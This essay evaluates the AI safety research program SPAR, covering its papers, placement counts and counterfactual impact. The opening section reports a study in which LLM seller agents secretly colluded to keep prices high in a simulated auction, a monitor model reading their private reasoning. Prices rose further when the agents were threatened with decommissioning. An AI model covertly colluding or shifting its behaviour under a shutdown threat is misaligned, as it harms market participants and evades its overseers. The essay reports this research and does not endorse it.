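At least one SPAR project appeared at an ICML workshop, though not at the main conference. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models acting as sellers would secretly cooperate to keep prices high. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, could each trade one lot of an unspecified metal per round for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Another model read the sellers' private reasoning and scored it for signs of coordination.

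The table gives the results when GPT-4.1 played every role. The last column is an estimate, found by dividing the sellers' total profit by the profit on one lot at the average price. They could have sold at most 150 lots.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
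| Messages, with a regulator watching | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, regulator and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers clearly coordinated more when they could send messages. The effect on prices is less certain, because each condition had only ten sessions and the 95% confidence intervals for the two average prices overlap. Pressure from the CEO had a much larger effect. When the prompt included a threat to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, prices rose to about $96, and they stayed there even when a regulator threatened to revoke licenses. Collusion didn't make the sellers richer, apparently because they held out for high prices and sold fewer lots. The study covered only two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently.

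This paper's six authors came from six institutions, did all the work as part of SPAR, and thank the program for connecting them. Andy Liu of Carnegie Mellon supervised the project. Ashgro paid for the computing, but it manages funds for AI safety projects, so the money may have originally come from another donor.

Other SPAR projects study how training goes wrong. In the Spring 2025 round, Azarbal and four co-authors compared seven methods of preventing emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They published the comparison on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. This kind of study suits a part-time team because members can test different methods in parallel.

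Frank Xiao, a SPAR mentee, worked with Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire on the related problem of unwanted habits that a model can pick up in the later stages of training. Developers struggle to find the training examples responsible. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they report that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can reveal such habits as they emerge. Aranguri and Xiao published it online on April 29, apparently in 2026.

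In *Lead, Own, Share*, Jacobine (2025) examines whether governments should use sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, to gain influence over AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The paper draws on how countries have managed natural resources and state-led development, and considers strategic funds, savings funds, and stabilization funds, which cushion economic shocks. Jacobine writes that such funds could buy computing infrastructure, parts of the supply chain, or shares in leading AI companies. The research organization Convergence Analysis published the paper in a section of its website labeled "spar-economics", which suggests that the author took part through SPAR and Convergence supervised the work.

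### How much of a paper is due to SPAR

None of these papers would show that SPAR caused the research, even if their authors had done all the work during a round. Mentors design their projects before any mentee applies, and SPAR invites them to use the program to advance their "research agenda". In the Spring 2026 catalog, for example, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley had already chosen a method for detecting deception inside a model, the behaviors to look for, and the part mentees would do. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* uses the projects on offer at SPAR and three similar programs to work out what senior researchers are betting on.

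Without SPAR, a mentor might have done the same project with their own students or a paid assistant, so the program's contribution is how much faster, better or larger the mentees made it. That could be the whole paper for a mentor with no students or budget, or only a few weeks saved for a professor with a large lab.

Credit is even harder to divide when several programs help with the same paper. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., NeurIPS 2024) traced chat models' refusals of harmful requests to a single pattern of internal activity. Arditi and Obeso began the work as SPAR mentees under Nina Panickssery, who had suggested looking for such a pattern. Arditi and another co-author then continued it at MATS under Neel Nanda. The Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support funded some of the authors, and the computer scientist Florian Tramèr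 provided computing power.

SPAR, MATS and both funders could each reasonably list this paper as a result of their support. A donor who added up their lists would count it four times, even though more than one of them may have been essential. Without SPAR, Arditi and Obeso might never have started the project, and without MATS it might have ended with the early experiments they posted online in 2023.

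### The count of 80 jobs

The evidence on careers comes mostly from Kairos itself. In its 2026 funding announcement, Kairos reports finding about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in any of its programs. It started with all its past program data and had an AI agent search for participants who now work in the field. Staff then checked each person by hand and kept only those whose employer they considered committed to AI safety or policy.

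Kairos calls the number conservative, and it probably is as a raw count of jobs, because an automated search will miss people with little online presence and the manual check removes wrong matches. But Kairos decided which employers to include, and it benefits from a high total. A list of the employers, without anyone's name, would let outsiders judge which jobs Kairos counted.

Kairos says it has trained more than 1,000 people, so 80 jobs would be a placement rate of about 8%. Both numbers cover all of Kairos's programs, and Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 were SPAR mentees, so SPAR's own rate can't be calculated from them. Even if all 80 had been among the 870 mentees in the three rounds between Spring 2025 and Spring 2026, the rate for those rounds would be only about 9%.

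The two numbers may not cover the same people either. The 1,000 were trained in just under two years, while "all historical program data" could include people who took part before Kairos took over a program. Recent participants also lower the rate. More than 400 SPAR mentees finished in May 2026, a few months before the announcement, and many were presumably still students. If none of the 80 came from that round, the rate among everyone else would be about 13%.

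The count also leaves out people who contribute without taking a full-time job. SPAR's list of mentors in January 2026 included Andy Arditi, Ariana Azarbal and Juan Vazquez, presumably the same people who worked on the papers about refusals, emergent misalignment and collusion. Former participants who return as mentors help SPAR grow even if they are never counted among the 80.

### Whether they would have found these jobs anyway

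A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. If half of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, Kairos would have added 40 people to it. The effect on the field could be smaller still if their employers would otherwise have hired someone almost as good.

Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 are mainly due to its work, because its programs are aimed at people new to the field, many of the 80 had not taken part in any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after its programs.

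These are good reasons to think the effect is more than zero, but they don't show how large it is. No other program deserves credit for someone who attended only Kairos's programs, but that person might have joined another program or applied for a job directly if SPAR had rejected them. Anyone who applies to SPAR already knows about AI safety and wants to work on it. The surveys could show whether people's plans changed during a round, but Kairos hasn't published the results, and some plans would have changed without SPAR.

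One of SPAR's own success stories shows why it is hard to credit a job to the program. A mentee called Greta was offered an AI safety job at Google during the program and started as it ended. Greta says SPAR "no doubt helped", and the experience may well have mattered in an interview. But the offer came partway through a three-month program, so she may have applied before it began.

Kairos could get much better evidence of SPAR's effect from the people it turns away. Thousands now apply each round, and mentors must often choose between nearly equal candidates. Kairos could ask mentors to name the applicants they almost accepted, then run the same automated search on them a year or two later. If 10% of mentees and 8% of these runners-up had found jobs in the field, SPAR's effect would be about two percentage points. The comparison would be imperfect, since mentors presumably chose the stronger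 candidates and some runners-up would join other programs. But it would be cheap, and more convincing than asking participants what helped them.

### How soon participants contribute

Kairos estimates that its most promising participants, perhaps the top 30% of people in the Pathfinder Fellowship and the top tenth at SPAR, take five to nine months to start doing useful work. It bases this on several kinds of evidence, including the number of people it has seen move into the field unusually fast.

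The timing of the count could make these moves look faster than they are. SPAR's Fall 2025 mentees finished in December, eight or nine months before the announcement, so any of them who already had a job found it within about that time. Those who will take two years to find one aren't in the count yet. Kairos could correct for this by comparing the share of each round who were working in the field nine months after it ended. If that share rose from one round to the next, people would really be moving faster.

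The change may still be real, since people who drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety could contribute quickly. But Kairos doesn't define useful work or say how many people the estimate is based on.

### How MATS measures its alumni

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS got 123 responses to a survey that asked alumni about their jobs, publications, funding and what they thought the program had done for them. It breaks down the outcomes for 106 of these people by cohort. Of those 106, about 64% had published something since MATS, and about a third had a paper at a top conference.

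Publication rates were much lower among recent alumni. In the two latest cohorts, 33% and 40% of alumni had published, compared with 70% and 75% in the two before. Kairos's count has the same problem with recent participants, and Kairos could also report its results by round.

The survey's job figures are less reliable. The share working at AI safety organizations is 83% to 100% in the breakdown by cohort, but 50% to 80% or more in the accompanying summary. In the latest cohort, 94% supposedly work at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap or something is mislabeled. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

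Kairos's method avoids that bias because it doesn't depend on people answering a survey. Kairos's 8% isn't comparable to the rates from MATS, because Kairos divides by everyone it trained, while MATS divides only by those who replied.

The survey does help explain how such a program might work. Respondents most often said they gained better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping people prove their ability to employers. SPAR likewise tells its own applicants that their work will be a "strong signal for future opportunities". Such a signal is useful if employers would otherwise overlook good people, but the field gains much less if participants would have been hired anyway or if they take jobs from equally good candidates.

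### Whether safety training speeds up AI companies

Even a large effect on careers might not be good. A reader of the funding announcement asked how Kairos would make sure the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. Companies need some safety research to make their products reliable enough to sell. The reader argued that more safety research could make things worse if the main obstacle to a good outcome is political.

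The reply came from someone who runs a university AI safety group and doesn't work for Kairos. They thought Kairos selects people who care about the risks and helps them think about questions such as whether to work at an AI company at all. They also argued that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more powerful, so training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if Kairos also accidentally trained one researcher who makes AI more powerful. They pointed out that Kairos supports people in policy too, although its status as a US charity limits its political work.

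The first reader wasn't satisfied, and asked people to imagine that AI progress needs nine capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, for every safety researcher. High salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities work. If safety researchers are in short supply, each new one allows nine capabilities researchers to be productive, and training one of each speeds up AI. If capabilities researchers are scarcer, an extra safety researcher doesn't change the speed.

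The reply depends on safety research offsetting the harm from capabilities research, while the objection depends on companies needing both to advance. Each assumption probably holds for some projects. A better way to prevent emergent misalignment could make a company's models safer and easier to sell. Jacobine's paper on public ownership is much less likely to help a company release its next model sooner.

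The reply also doesn't cover what happens to people who join an AI company and later conclude that they are doing harm. The first reader wanted a robust program to encourage such people to leave, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing so. Kairos hasn't said how many of the 80 work at AI companies. That number would show how much of Kairos's work the objection applies to, though it wouldn't settle the argument.
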